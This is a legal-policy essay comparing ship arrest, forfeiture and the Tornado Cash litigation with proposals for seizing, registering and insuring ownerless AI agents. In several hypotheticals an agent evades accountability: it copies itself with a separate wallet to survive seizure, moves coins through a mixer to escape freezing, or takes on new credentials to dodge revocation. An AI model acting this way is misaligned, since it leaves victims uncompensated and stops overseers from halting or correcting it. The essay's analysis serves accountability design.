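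As a Supreme Court justice, Holmes refused to take the fiction to its logical end. *The Western Maid* (1922) concerned collisions involving ships in US government service. At the time, nobody could sue the government without its consent. One of the ships, the pilot boat *Liberty*, had since gone back to its private owners. If the *Liberty* itself had done wrong, a victim should have been able to arrest it once the government no longer had it. Holmes, writing for the majority, held that no liability had ever arisen, because nobody could have enforced it when the collision happened.

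Later judges were more skeptical of the fiction that a ship is a legal person separate from its owner. In *Continental Grain Co. v. The FBL-585* (1960), a cargo owner sued both a barge and the company that owned it, then argued that the case couldn't move to a more convenient court because the barge was a separate defendant. The Supreme Court allowed the move because there was really one dispute with one company.

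The House of Lords rejected personification for English law in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1998). A fire had damaged a cargo of munitions on its way from Sweden to India. The Indian government won a small judgment against the shipowner in India for a few missing shells, then brought an action in rem in England for about £2.6 million, claiming that the whole cargo was ruined. A British statute bars a claimant who has won abroad from suing the same party again on the same claim. India argued that it had first sued a company and was now suing a ship, so the parties were different. Lord Steyn considered personification a legal fiction that had once been necessary but now obscured the law. He held that the owner is a party to an action in rem from the time the claimant serves the proceedings, so India's second claim failed.

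The procedural theory fits most cases well. Owners usually appear, their insurers provide security, and the case then proceeds like an ordinary lawsuit about money. The theory also explains why a court will release a ship in return for an insurer's letter, which would be odd if the ship itself were the wrongdoer.

The theory that an action against a ship is really against its owner has trouble explaining maritime liens enforced against innocent people. In *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851), a steamship hit another vessel and was then sold to someone who knew nothing about the accident. The Privy Council let the victims enforce their lien against the ship. If the action was really against the new owner, it is hard to see why he should have been liable. The court didn't have to answer that question in *The Indian Grace*, because the claim for the munitions rested on a statute and not on a maritime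 lien. *The China* is difficult for the same reason as *The Bold Buccleugh*, since American law gave the victim no claim against the owner that an arrest could have helped to enforce.

Holmes's practical explanation fits these cases better than either theory. If a sale ended the lien, an owner could escape it by selling quickly, and a victim who can't find the owner also can't find out whom the owner employed. These are good reasons to let victims take a ship, whether or not a ship can do wrong. The theories lead to the same result when no owner appears, because American and English courts can both give default judgment against the ship and sell it.

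### Ships that nobody comes back for

Courts cannot always sanction a ship. It may sink or stay away from ports with reliable courts, and government ships are generally immune from arrest. Leibo and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that maritime law creates a defendant that "can always be sanctioned". An American action in rem also reaches only the ship that carries the lien, not others in the same fleet, although a claimant can sometimes attach the owner's other property by suing the owner separately in personam.

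The more common difficulty is that the owner doesn't want the ship back. The threat of losing a ship puts pressure on its owner only if the ship is worth more than the owner would have to pay to keep it. Otherwise, the owner may stop responding and leave the crew on board. Under the Maritime Labour Convention, a shipowner abandons seafarers if it doesn't pay for their journey home, leaves them without necessary support, or cuts ties with them, which includes not paying their wages for at least two months.

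The International Transport Workers' Federation (2026) counted 410 abandonments of ships in 2025, with 6,223 seafarers on board. That was up from 312 in 2024 and 20 in 2016, though better reporting probably accounts for part of the increase. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, keeps a joint database with the International Labour Organization. The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* gives the database's total for 2025 as 409 cases on 364 vessels, so the crews of some ships must have been abandoned more than once that year. Another 103 cases followed between January and mid-April 2026.

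Owners owed the crews abandoned in 2025 $25.8 million, and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) had recovered $16.5 million, or about 64%. At the start of 2026, 163 of the cases were resolved and 176 were not. Unknown flags and insurers help to explain why owners are hard to pursue. ITF listed the flag as unknown for 46 of the ships and the insurer as unknown for 192.

Crew wages rank high, but seafarers don't simply have abandoned ships arrested and sold, probably because the cost of guarding a ship can use up the sale proceeds. The average debt is about $63,000 per abandonment, and many abandoned ships are old. Suppose such a ship would sell for $400,000 as scrap and costs $4,000 a day to guard. If the court sells it after 20 days, custody costs $80,000 and the crew can be paid in full. After 100 days, custody costs the entire $400,000 and the crew get nothing, even though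 no other creditor ranks ahead of them.

American law lets crews sue for wages without paying court fees or posting security in advance. The ITF recorded no abandonments in North America in 2025, compared with 61 in Turkey and 54 in the United Arab Emirates. This may be partly because crews in North America can have a ship arrested and sold, but strict port inspections probably also keep the worst ships away.

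A long detention can trap people as well as ships. In June 2026 The Maritime Executive's *Four Indian Seafarers Rescued from Abandoned Ship After 10 Months* reported that the Turkish government had to step in to get four men off a decrepit cargo ship. Egyptian authorities detained another ship, the *Aman*, in 2017 because its safety certificates had expired, and a court made its chief officer, Mohammad Aisha, its legal guardian. He could not go home until April 2021. The court apparently wanted a person to answer for the ship, but Aisha had not caused the problem and could not afford to fix it.

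Arresting a ship gives the authorities control of it, but somebody still has to make the ship and its cargo safe, and the cargo can be the more dangerous of the two. The *Rhosus* stopped in Beirut in 2013 with about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can explode. Port officials judged the ship unfit to sail, creditors had it arrested, and the owner abandoned it. The arrest worked legally, since the ship never left. But the authorities moved the cargo to a warehouse in the port, where it stayed until it exploded in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people.

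### Ships with nobody on board

When a cargo ship steers itself, it is harder to say who is in charge. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. It defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, so it accepts that software may navigate, but it says every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene.

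The master may work on land, in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time, and the next one needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The code also says that software should be traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. The software's records should be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, and the ship's systems should keep them for at least 30 days.

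These provisions give investigators a person to question after an accident, much as Germany's rule on technical supervisors does for driverless cars, but they do not determine who pays. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, explains that the code assigns operational responsibility and leaves civil and criminal liability to other law. Neves da Luz worries less about a responsibility gap than about a "capability gap", in which a master is formally responsible but lacks the information, time or authority to act effectively, as when a warning comes ten seconds before a collision. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* also describes a tension in the code's aims, since a ship that keeps humans at the core of its operation may not count as autonomous.

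A victim could probably still arrest an autonomous ship in the United States, because federal law defines a vessel as any watercraft that people use, or could use, for transport on water, and does not mention a crew. Holding the ship liable for a collision would be harder, because that requires fault in its navigation. In *The China*, a human pilot had made the mistake, but the owner of a ship that steered itself could argue that no human was careless.

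The victim would have two good replies. Since *The Pennsylvania* (1873), a ship that breaks a rule meant to prevent collisions has had to prove that the breach could not have caused the accident. American courts also presume that a moving ship is at fault if it hits a stationary one. Both rules depend on what the ship did, so the dredging company in Norfolk could rely on them without knowing why the software turned too wide. The owner could still try to rebut the presumption of fault by showing that reasonable care would not have prevented the accident.

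The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The drafters will have to consider what happens when an owner stops paying the remote operations centre. Under the present code, a ship that can no longer operate within its limits should enter a predefined safe state, such as stopping and holding its position. A ship whose owner has disappeared might stay in that state until its fuel ran out, with no crew on board to call for help.

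## Could courts seize an AI agent or its assets in the same way?

Marshals can't board an ownerless AI agent as they can a ship, but the agent may have money, a rented server and a copy of its software somewhere. Leibo and colleagues propose that courts treat such an agent much as admiralty courts treat a ship. If it harms someone and nobody can find an owner, the court would give judgment against the agent itself. Officials could then seize its operating capital, the money that keeps it running, or the court could order the "arrest" of its core software.

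Leibo and colleagues would grant the agent a form of legal personhood for this purpose, but a court may not need to do so. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* points out, nobody in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) thought the wine had rights or duties. Suing the casks let the court decide who should get the wine even if the owner was unknown or absent, and such a ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property. An agent's software and money are things too, so a court could treat them like the wine if it had a legal basis.

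In 2019, before today's AI agents existed, Dana Koerner proposed letting patients put a lien on a surgical robot that injures them, according to *Legal Liability for Artificially Intelligent "Robot Lawyers"* (Loy, 2022). Koerner relied on *The China*, in which the Supreme Court held a steamship liable for its pilot's mistake. The comparison suits a surgical robot because the robot can cost more than a million dollars and stands in a hospital, where a court can seize it. Loy was writing about software that gives legal advice without a human lawyer's supervision. In Loy's view, such software has no inherent value, so the lien would have to attach to its revenue. A court could enforce that lien against a payment company that collects the software's fees, but not easily against customers around the world who pay in cryptocurrency.

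None of these proposals is law. A maritime lien arises only in admiralty, so the bookseller can't claim one over the agent that ordered the ice. American courts can attach a defendant's property in other civil cases, but the Supreme Court has limited this power. In *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), a shareholder sued executives of the Greyhound bus company in Delaware by having the court seize their shares, although the events had happened in Oregon. The Court held that a case against property is about people's interests in it, so those people need a sufficient connection with the state. A judge can't easily apply that test to an owner nobody has identified. A claimant would probably have a stronger case for attaching money that the agent made from the disputed transaction than money it merely kept in the same state.

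Congress could create a new action in rem, as it did for domain names in the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999. A trademark owner who can't find the person behind an infringing domain name can sue the name itself. In 2000 a federal court in Virginia reasoned that Congress could "make data property and assign its place of registration as its situs", meaning its legal location. In such a suit, the court can only cancel or transfer the name, so Loy wants any similar law for software to allow damages as well. The benefit would be limited, because a judgment in rem can't collect more than the property is worth.

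### What a marshal could hold

Arrest works well against a ship because the marshal can identify the ship named in the warrant, and the ship is in one place and worth a lot of money. It also can't do anything while the marshal holds it, and its owner usually wants it back. An agent has several parts, and each has only some of these qualities.

| Thing | Can the court identify it? | Is it in one place? | Could the court sell it? | Does holding it stop the agent? | Would anyone pay to get it back? |
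|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, until someone alters them | Rarely | Only if they are secret | Not if other copies exist | Only if they are secret |
| Running process | Yes, with the host's help | Yes, until it moves | Probably not | Yes, for that copy | Rarely |
| Rented computing power | Yes, from the host's records | Yes | At best the host refunds it | Yes, on that machine | Rarely |
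| Domain name | Yes | Yes, at the registry | Sometimes | It only takes down the website | If customers use the site |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Yes, by its address | No, and several copies may have the key | Yes | Not until the bills come due | Yes |

The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the model. A court can identify the file exactly with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents, but changing a single number produces a different hash. If the agent runs on an open model, anyone can replace a seized copy within hours by downloading another, and nobody would bid for it at auction. Loy's remark about inherent value is right for such a model but wrong for the secret weights of a leading company, which may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The victim of that company's agent can sue the company, though. If a thief took the weights and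 released the agent, the company could reclaim them, leaving nothing for the agent's victims.

Stopping the running process is the closest equivalent to arresting a ship. A hosting company can pause the virtual machine running the agent and save an image of its disk and memory. The agent can't act while the machine is paused, and the image preserves evidence of what it was doing. Storing a model with 30 billion parameters costs less than $2 a month at ordinary cloud prices, so storage would not use up the victim's money as guarding an old freighter does.

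A court could not sensibly end the case by auctioning the agent, as it usually would with an arrested ship, because the buyer would get the same software that caused the harm. A ship's buyer can hire a more careful crew. The judge would probably have to order the agent deleted, or let somebody keep it only for research.

Copies also make it hard to decide what to arrest. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents can split into separate versions, make identical copies, or merge with other agents. If one of ten identical agents caused harm and a court followed American admiralty law, which spares the rest of the fleet, the other nine would keep running, though each would probably make the same mistake in the same situation. The case for stopping all ten is therefore stronger than the case for arresting a sister ship, which has a different captain.

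Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that copies itself and gets new credentials to a "phoenix company", whose owners leave the debts in an old company and start again under a new name. They would therefore require agents to register before doing business, and let courts revoke the registration. That would work only against an agent that needed to deal with businesses that check registration.

### When the state takes the property

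Governments can already take property whose owner is missing, through civil forfeiture. The government sues property connected with an offence and keeps the property if it wins. The practice descends from cases like those against the *Palmyra* and the *Malek Adhel*. The government doesn't have to convict anyone, so it can proceed even if the offender is dead, abroad or unknown.

Supplemental Rule G of the federal rules sets out the procedure for civil forfeiture. As in a ship arrest, the case starts with a sworn complaint that describes the property. The complaint must also identify the statute that allows the forfeiture and give enough facts to support a reasonable belief that the government can prove its case. Unless the government already has the property or a court has restrained it, a judge must find probable cause before issuing a warrant. The government can generally sue wherever part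 of the offence took place, so it doesn't have to establish the location of an asset such as bitcoin.

The government must then publish a notice, usually on an official website for at least 30 days in a row. It must also write to anyone who reasonably appears to have a claim. Someone who gets no letter has 60 days from the first day of the web notice to file a claim. Claimants must give their name, explain their interest in the property, and sign the claim under penalty of perjury. An agent could perhaps find the notice and fill in the form, but software can't swear an oath or hold an interest in property. A human hiding behind the agent would have to give their name, which most wouldn't want to do. If nobody files a claim, the government can ask for a default judgment.

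But forfeiture depends on an offence, and when only software acted there may not have been one. If an ownerless agent broke into a company's computers and nobody had meant it to, the government would struggle to prove a crime under the federal hacking statute, as it would in the Medicare case. Without a crime, there are no criminal proceeds to take. The *Malek Adhel* doesn't solve this problem, because a human captain fired on the other ships. Forfeiture works much better if a fraudster built the agent to cheat people and then died, since the government can prove what the fraudster intended. For other agents, Congress would have to allow forfeiture for conduct that would be a crime if a human did it on purpose.

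Forfeited money also goes to the government rather than directly to the victims. Victims can petition the Justice Department for a share, but they must show that the offence caused their loss, and the department has wide discretion over whether to pay.

### Constitutional limits on forfeiture

The US Constitution doesn't always protect innocent owners from forfeiture. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), Tina Bennis lost her share of a car because her husband, without her knowledge, had sex with a prostitute in it. The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture by five votes to four, relying partly on the old ship cases. In 2000 Congress gave innocent owners a defence to most federal forfeitures. An heir who had never heard of a dead relative's agent might therefore be able to keep some of its money, but the defence generally doesn't let heirs keep the proceeds of a crime.

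A forfeiture can also be unconstitutional because it is too large. Richard Austin sold two grams of cocaine in South Dakota, and the government tried to take his mobile home and his car repair shop. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the ban on excessive fines covers civil forfeiture when the forfeiture is at least partly a punishment. Courts have since asked whether the forfeiture is grossly disproportionate to the offence. An owner would struggle to argue that it was if the agent had caused more damage than it could pay for. The argument would be more plausible if the government took a million-dollar trading agent over one small illegal purchase.

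In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), Alabama police had seized two women's cars after finding drugs while other people were driving the cars. The women wanted an early hearing on whether the state could keep the cars until the forfeiture case was over. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate, earlier one. Customers with money in an agent's wallet could therefore wait months for a chance to get it back, even if they had done nothing wrong.

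### How officials take digital money

To seize cryptocurrency, officials generally need the private key, which works like a password for the wallet. Anyone who has the key can send the coins to another address, so when officials find it, they quickly move the coins to a government-controlled wallet.

The FBI did this after Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom to hackers in May 2021. It followed the payment on the public blockchain and obtained the key to the wallet where much of the money ended up. In June it recovered 63.7 bitcoins, then worth about $2.3 million. In 2022 federal investigators seized more than 94,000 bitcoins, worth about $3.6 billion, that hackers had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex six years earlier. They found the keys in a file that one suspect had saved in an online storage account.

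If an agent keeps its key in an ordinary file on the server, the image that the host saves during an arrest will contain the key, so officials could also get the money. But if the agent generated the key inside a sealed part of the processor, as agents on Spore.fun can, officials could hold the machine without being able to spend the coins. Switching off the machine might make the money unrecoverable.

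Officials don't need the key if a company controls the coins. An exchange that holds cryptocurrency for its customers can hand it over, much as a bank would. Officials can also turn to the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens that a company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, wrote software that lets them block any address from sending their tokens. Tether can also destroy the blocked tokens and issue new ones to someone else. In 2023 Tether froze about $225 million that investigators had linked to investment scams, and in June 2025 the Justice Department filed a civil forfeiture case against the money.

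The GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law, will require stablecoin issuers licensed under it to be technically able to freeze, seize or destroy coins when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

An agent that expects its stablecoins to be frozen can swap them for ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, which no issuer can freeze. Hadfield and colleagues want procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts, but they warn that strict controls on ordinary payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it. That could prevent some accidents by well-made agents, but someone who adapts an open model can remove the refusal with further training.

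### The code that nobody could own

In 2022 the US Treasury tried to stop people from using Tornado Cash, software that its makers could no longer change. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett explained how it works. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. A user who wants to hide the source of 100 ether sends it to a contract that pools deposits of that size, and gets a secret code in return. Later the user gives the contract the code and withdraws 100 ether to a different wallet. When thousands of people use the pool, it is very hard to tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

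Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov put the first contracts on Ethereum in 2019. They could change the pools at first, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 contracts have been impossible to alter or remove since then.

North Korea's Lazarus Group, which steals cryptocurrency to fund weapons programmes, laundered money through Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. The Treasury put the mixer on its sanctions list in August 2022. In November it issued a new listing that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and barred Americans from using the mixer's pools. The Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who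 had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. A federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury.

On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning a thing requires some control over it, including the power to keep others out. Nobody has that power over the permanent contracts. Even the sanctions hadn't kept the North Koreans out, because the contracts still worked for anyone with an internet connection.

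The Treasury also pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that contracts and services still had to be things that someone could own. He also said the smart contracts weren't contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and here there was only software on one side. The trial judge had compared them to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone who puts in a coin, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He took services to involve human effort, so he considered the smart contracts tools that people used in providing a service, not services themselves.

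One weakness of the ruling is that a ring at the bottom of the ocean still belongs to someone, even though its owner can't use it or exclude others from it. Willett might reply that somebody could in principle recover the ring, whereas the developers had permanently given up control of the contracts. Still, his approach rewards developers for giving up control, because the Treasury can sanction software that has an off switch but not software whose developers have destroyed the switch. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that legislation requiring decentralised organisations to use upgradeable contracts could bring those contracts within the sanctions power. The law firm BCLP similarly thinks that *Van Loon* wouldn't protect the many such organisations that keep some control over their networks (BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction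 Tornado Cash*).

*Van Loon* probably doesn't put AI agents beyond seizure. An agent's model runs on ordinary computers, and whoever controls one of those computers can switch it off or delete its copy of the model, so each copy is something a person can own. The agent's coins are also property, even if they pass through a contract that isn't property. But sanctions could be harder to apply, because if a service requires human effort, as in Willett's view, the work an agent does by itself may not count as one.

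### After the ruling

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports that the government had accused the mixer of helping to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million that Lazarus had stolen. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, the Treasury said it was using its discretion and didn't concede that the court had forced it to act, so the plaintiffs feared it would list Tornado Cash again. In April the trial court in Texas declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. One founder, Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list.

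The developers were easier to punish than the code. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. It found that criminals had laundered more than $2 billion with the tool he had helped to develop and maintain (District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024)). The Dutch courts released him in early 2025 to work on his appeal. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports that at a 2026 event his lawyer, Judith de Boer, asked whether somebody should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with code that he can't change. The appeal had no date then, but the panel's moderator hoped for 2027.

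De Boer's point is strong for someone who simply wrote the code, but weaker for someone who chose to make harmful software unstoppable or kept running a business around it. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business. The business moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, according to *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. A retrial on those charges is due to start on 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). As of August 2026, the judge had not decided whether to acquit him. His lawyers cite a recent Supreme Court ruling that the internet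 provider Cox wasn't responsible for customers who pirated music.

Tornado Cash's contracts still work. In November 2026, a hacker who had stolen $270 million in cryptocurrency began moving tens of millions of dollars into Tornado Cash after two months of inactivity (Barrington, 2026, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*). An ownerless agent could use the same pools to hide its savings. The authorities have more influence over the stablecoins that pass through such contracts than over the contracts themselves. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of its own stablecoins held at Tornado Cash addresses, so the contracts couldn't release that money even though no one could alter the contracts.

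### What the victim would get back

Suppose an ownerless agent that sells data-cleaning services online deletes a customer's records by mistake, costing the customer $300,000. The agent has $40,000 in stablecoins and $5,000 of prepaid computing time. Suppose also that the legislature has created an action in rem against agents, and the customer wins.

If the court seizes everything, the customer recovers

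($40,000 + $5,000) / $300,000 = 15%.

This assumes that the host refunds the computing time in full. If its terms rule out refunds, the customer gets only the stablecoins, or about 13% of the loss. If the agent has also swapped half of those for ether and sent it through a mixer before the issuer acts, the customer gets less than 7%. Even with a full refund and no missing coins, a legal bill of $15,000 would leave the customer with $30,000, or 10% of the loss.

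The dredging company in Norfolk did much better because a ship costs millions of dollars, so anyone who sends one to sea puts a lot of property at risk. An agent, by contrast, can cause a large loss with very little money. The most harmful agents could even have the fewest assets, if they spend everything they earn on computing power.

Loy's lien on revenue could in theory recover more. Suppose the agent earns $2,000 a month more than it spends. If the court took the $40,000 and left the agent its computing time, the agent would still owe the customer $260,000, which would take almost 11 years to pay off. Meanwhile, the court would have to let an agent that had already destroyed one customer's records keep working for others, under a supervisor who would also have to be paid.

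Seizing everything would stop the agent only if it had no working copy elsewhere. A copy on another host that relied on the same wallet would need new income before its next bill was due. But the agent may have given the copy its own wallet with, say, $4,000. If running the copy costs $2,000 a month, it has two months to find customers, and it can keep running for as long as its income covers its costs. If the copy then deletes another customer's records, causing a second $300,000 loss, and has nothing left to seize, the two customers together will have recovered 7.5% of their losses.

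## Would registration, identification and insurance make agents reachable?

The customers of the data-cleaning agent recovered so little partly because nobody had set money aside for them in advance. Before an agent starts work, a legislature could require a person or company to register as the party responsible for it and prove that they can pay for damage. That party would then be subject to lawsuits, fines and court orders. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most efforts to govern AI focus on which rules to adopt, but that rules also need legal infrastructure to work, such as a registration system for autonomous agents.

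### Planes, drones, ships and trucks

American law generally forbids flying an unregistered aircraft. A registered one displays a number that anyone can look up to find the owner. A number painted on a drone would be too small to read from the ground, so most drones must broadcast an identifier by radio, along with the positions of the drone and its controls. Bystanders can pick up this "remote ID" on a phone, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the police can match it to an owner. The system works only if police use it, and in 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that many local forces knew little about it.

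Large ships have a seven-digit IMO number that stays the same when the ship changes its name, flag or owner. Under a 1992 convention on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must also have a certificate of insurance. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which can't refuse because the owner is bankrupt. (The United States hasn't joined the convention and issues its own certificates.)

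Trucking has the most complete system. An American company that carries other people's freight across state lines in large trucks must have at least $750,000 of liability cover. Its insurer has to pay a victim's judgment up to that amount even if the policy doesn't list the truck that caused the crash, and can then try to recover the money from the company. The company must also name someone in each state where it operates who will accept court papers. The insurer must give the federal regulator 30 days' notice before cancelling the policy, and a company that doesn't find new cover loses its authority to operate.

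| Activity | Identifier | Whom it leads to | Financial security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private flying in the US | Number on the aircraft | Registered owner | No general federal requirement |
| Drones in the US | Radio broadcast | Registered owner, through the FAA | No general federal requirement |
| Oil tankers under the 1992 convention | IMO number on the ship | Owner and insurer | Rises with size, up to about $120 million |
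| Interstate trucking in the US | Number on the truck | Trucking company and insurer | $750,000 for ordinary freight, up to $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes |
| Driverless cars in California | Number plate | Permit holder | $5 million |

California lets a manufacturer meet its $5 million requirement with insurance, proof that it can cover the amount itself, or a surety bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the manufacturer doesn't. The amount is per manufacturer, not per car, and comes to less than $4,200 a car for Waymo's Bay Area fleet alone. Waymo's own wealth therefore protects victims much better than the requirement does. Fixed amounts also lose value as prices rise. The $750,000 requirement for trucks has not changed since 1985, although prices have roughly tripled.

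### Rajagopalan's six layers

Rajagopalan bases a scheme for AI agents on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucks. Its six layers, as listed by Marginal Revolution, are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. Cowen and Pearson quote Rajagopalan's explanation of several of these layers in their essay on untethered agents.

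If the catering company had registered its purchasing agent under this scheme, the registration would name a human, or a human-owned entity, who answers for the agent. Identification would require the agent to show its identifier to the websites it visits, the software it calls and the businesses it trades with. Verification would presumably let the ice supplier check that the identifier is genuine and still valid. Before the agent could hold a wallet or make purchases, the company would have to show financial backing in proportion to what the agent may do. Traceability over the agent's life would keep the record accurate as the company updates, copies or sells the agent, and suspension would provide a way to stop it.

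If the financial layer worked like truck insurance, it could also reveal that an agent had become ownerless. When the catering company dissolved and stopped paying premiums, the insurer would cancel the policy and tell the registry, which would invalidate the agent's identifier 30 days later. The ice supplier would then refuse the next order, even if nobody had noticed that the agent had lost its owner. The policy would still cover the damage if the agent flooded the bookshop during those 30 days.

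### Tracing a flood to its owner

In August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues described an identification system that workshop participants had designed. An agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, registers the agent with a third-party registry. The agent then gets a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which Hadfield and colleagues compare to a number plate. It shows that a responsible legal person exists without revealing who that is.

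Suppose five tonnes of ice that nobody in the street ordered arrive in an empty yard, melt and flood the bookshop. The bookseller has never dealt with the agent, so the trace starts with the supplier's name on the delivery truck. The supplier asks for an identifier on large orders and has one on record for this order. The bookseller sues a John Doe and gets the court's permission to demand the registry's records. The registry matches the identifier to a principal, whose name a neutral third party holds in escrow and releases only through a legal process. The principal is a catering company. The bookseller adds the company to the lawsuit and serves it with the papers, but still has to prove negligence in the usual way.

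The registry can also hold an "agent profile", which describes the agent's underlying model, its principal and what the principal has authorised it to do. If the profile showed a limit of $500 an order, the supplier could refuse the five-tonne order and prevent the flood.

Hadfield and colleagues would let each business decide whether to check the profile and which parts to check. They argue that this avoids needless friction and that the system could start without new legislation. But a supplier paid in advance has little reason to ask who is responsible for damage to the neighbours. The bookseller, who needs the identifier most, had no chance to demand it. A legal duty to record an identifier for orders above a certain size would help more than an optional check.

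"Pairwise" identifiers also make it harder to see that one agent has harmed several people. In login systems that use them, each website gets a different identifier for the same user, so websites can't combine their records. If agents worked the same way, ten victims of one agent might hold ten different numbers. Only the registry could tell that the numbers referred to the same agent, and it would need a duty to look for such patterns.

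### Registration in return for protection

Werbach would offer legal benefits to attract agents into the system. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, though still as an object, and brings legal protections that encourage people to register voluntarily. Full registration requires a surety bond held through a smart contract and, for settling disputes, a "Ricardian contract" that both people and software can read. Werbach expects the registry to produce the information insurers need to price policies, so that the system can sustain itself without a government mandate.

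One of the incentives is limited liability, which caps what the people behind an agent can lose. As a safeguard, courts could "pierce the veil" and make those people pay in some cases. Whether this helps victims depends on whom they could have sued without it. Suppose an agent causes a loss L, its bond is B, and without registration a share q of victims would find a defendant who could pay in full, while the rest got nothing. If limited liability restricts every victim to the bond, victims do better on average when

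B > q × L.

With a $50,000 bond and a $300,000 loss, Werbach's bargain leaves victims better off on average only if fewer than about 17% of them could have found a solvent defendant. It therefore suits agents that probably have nobody solvent behind them, but victims of a rich company's agent would be better off with ordinary liability and no cap.

Blycha and colleagues propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which applies the law before each act an agent takes. An independent registry lists the agent as a "legal object" and ties it to at least one identified legal person. Software checks what the agent proposes to do against conditions attached to it, including the law that applies at that moment, and the responsible person can revoke the agent's authority. This should work well for a rule such as "ask before spending more than $500". It will be harder for software to decide whether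 an unusual order is negligent, since lawyers could disagree about that at length. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

They also support registration for the sake of deployers. They argue that imposing strict liability without a way to trace, manage and insure the risk could discourage companies from using agents at all.

### What exists at the end of 2026

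Technical standards have advanced faster than legal duties. Tech Policy Press describes one called Web Bot Auth, in which a bot's provider signs each request to a website with a private key so that the website can check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Visa built its system for recognising shopping agents on the same method. The signature identifies the company that provides the agent, but not necessarily the person who told it what to do.

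Work on tracing that person continues. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, met in San Francisco. One session focused on how agents delegate tasks and how to trace them.

It's hard to say how many agents identify themselves. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, reported in July 2026 that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700%, according to Hadfield and colleagues. There seems to be no published figure for the share of those requests that carried a verified identity.

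No country appears to have a law in force that generally requires AI agents to register or carry insurance. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI, according to a quote in Forkast. In June Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. His bill would have the Federal Trade Commission register providers that certify that they meet duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity, and would require large platforms to let registered agents work on their sites (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). That access would be a strong reason to register, at least for a company that sells shopping agents.

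The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but an agent that buys ice would not normally count as high-risk. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were widely used. They argue that the Act can work poorly for agents because it relies on industry self-regulation and because of how it divides monitoring and enforcement.

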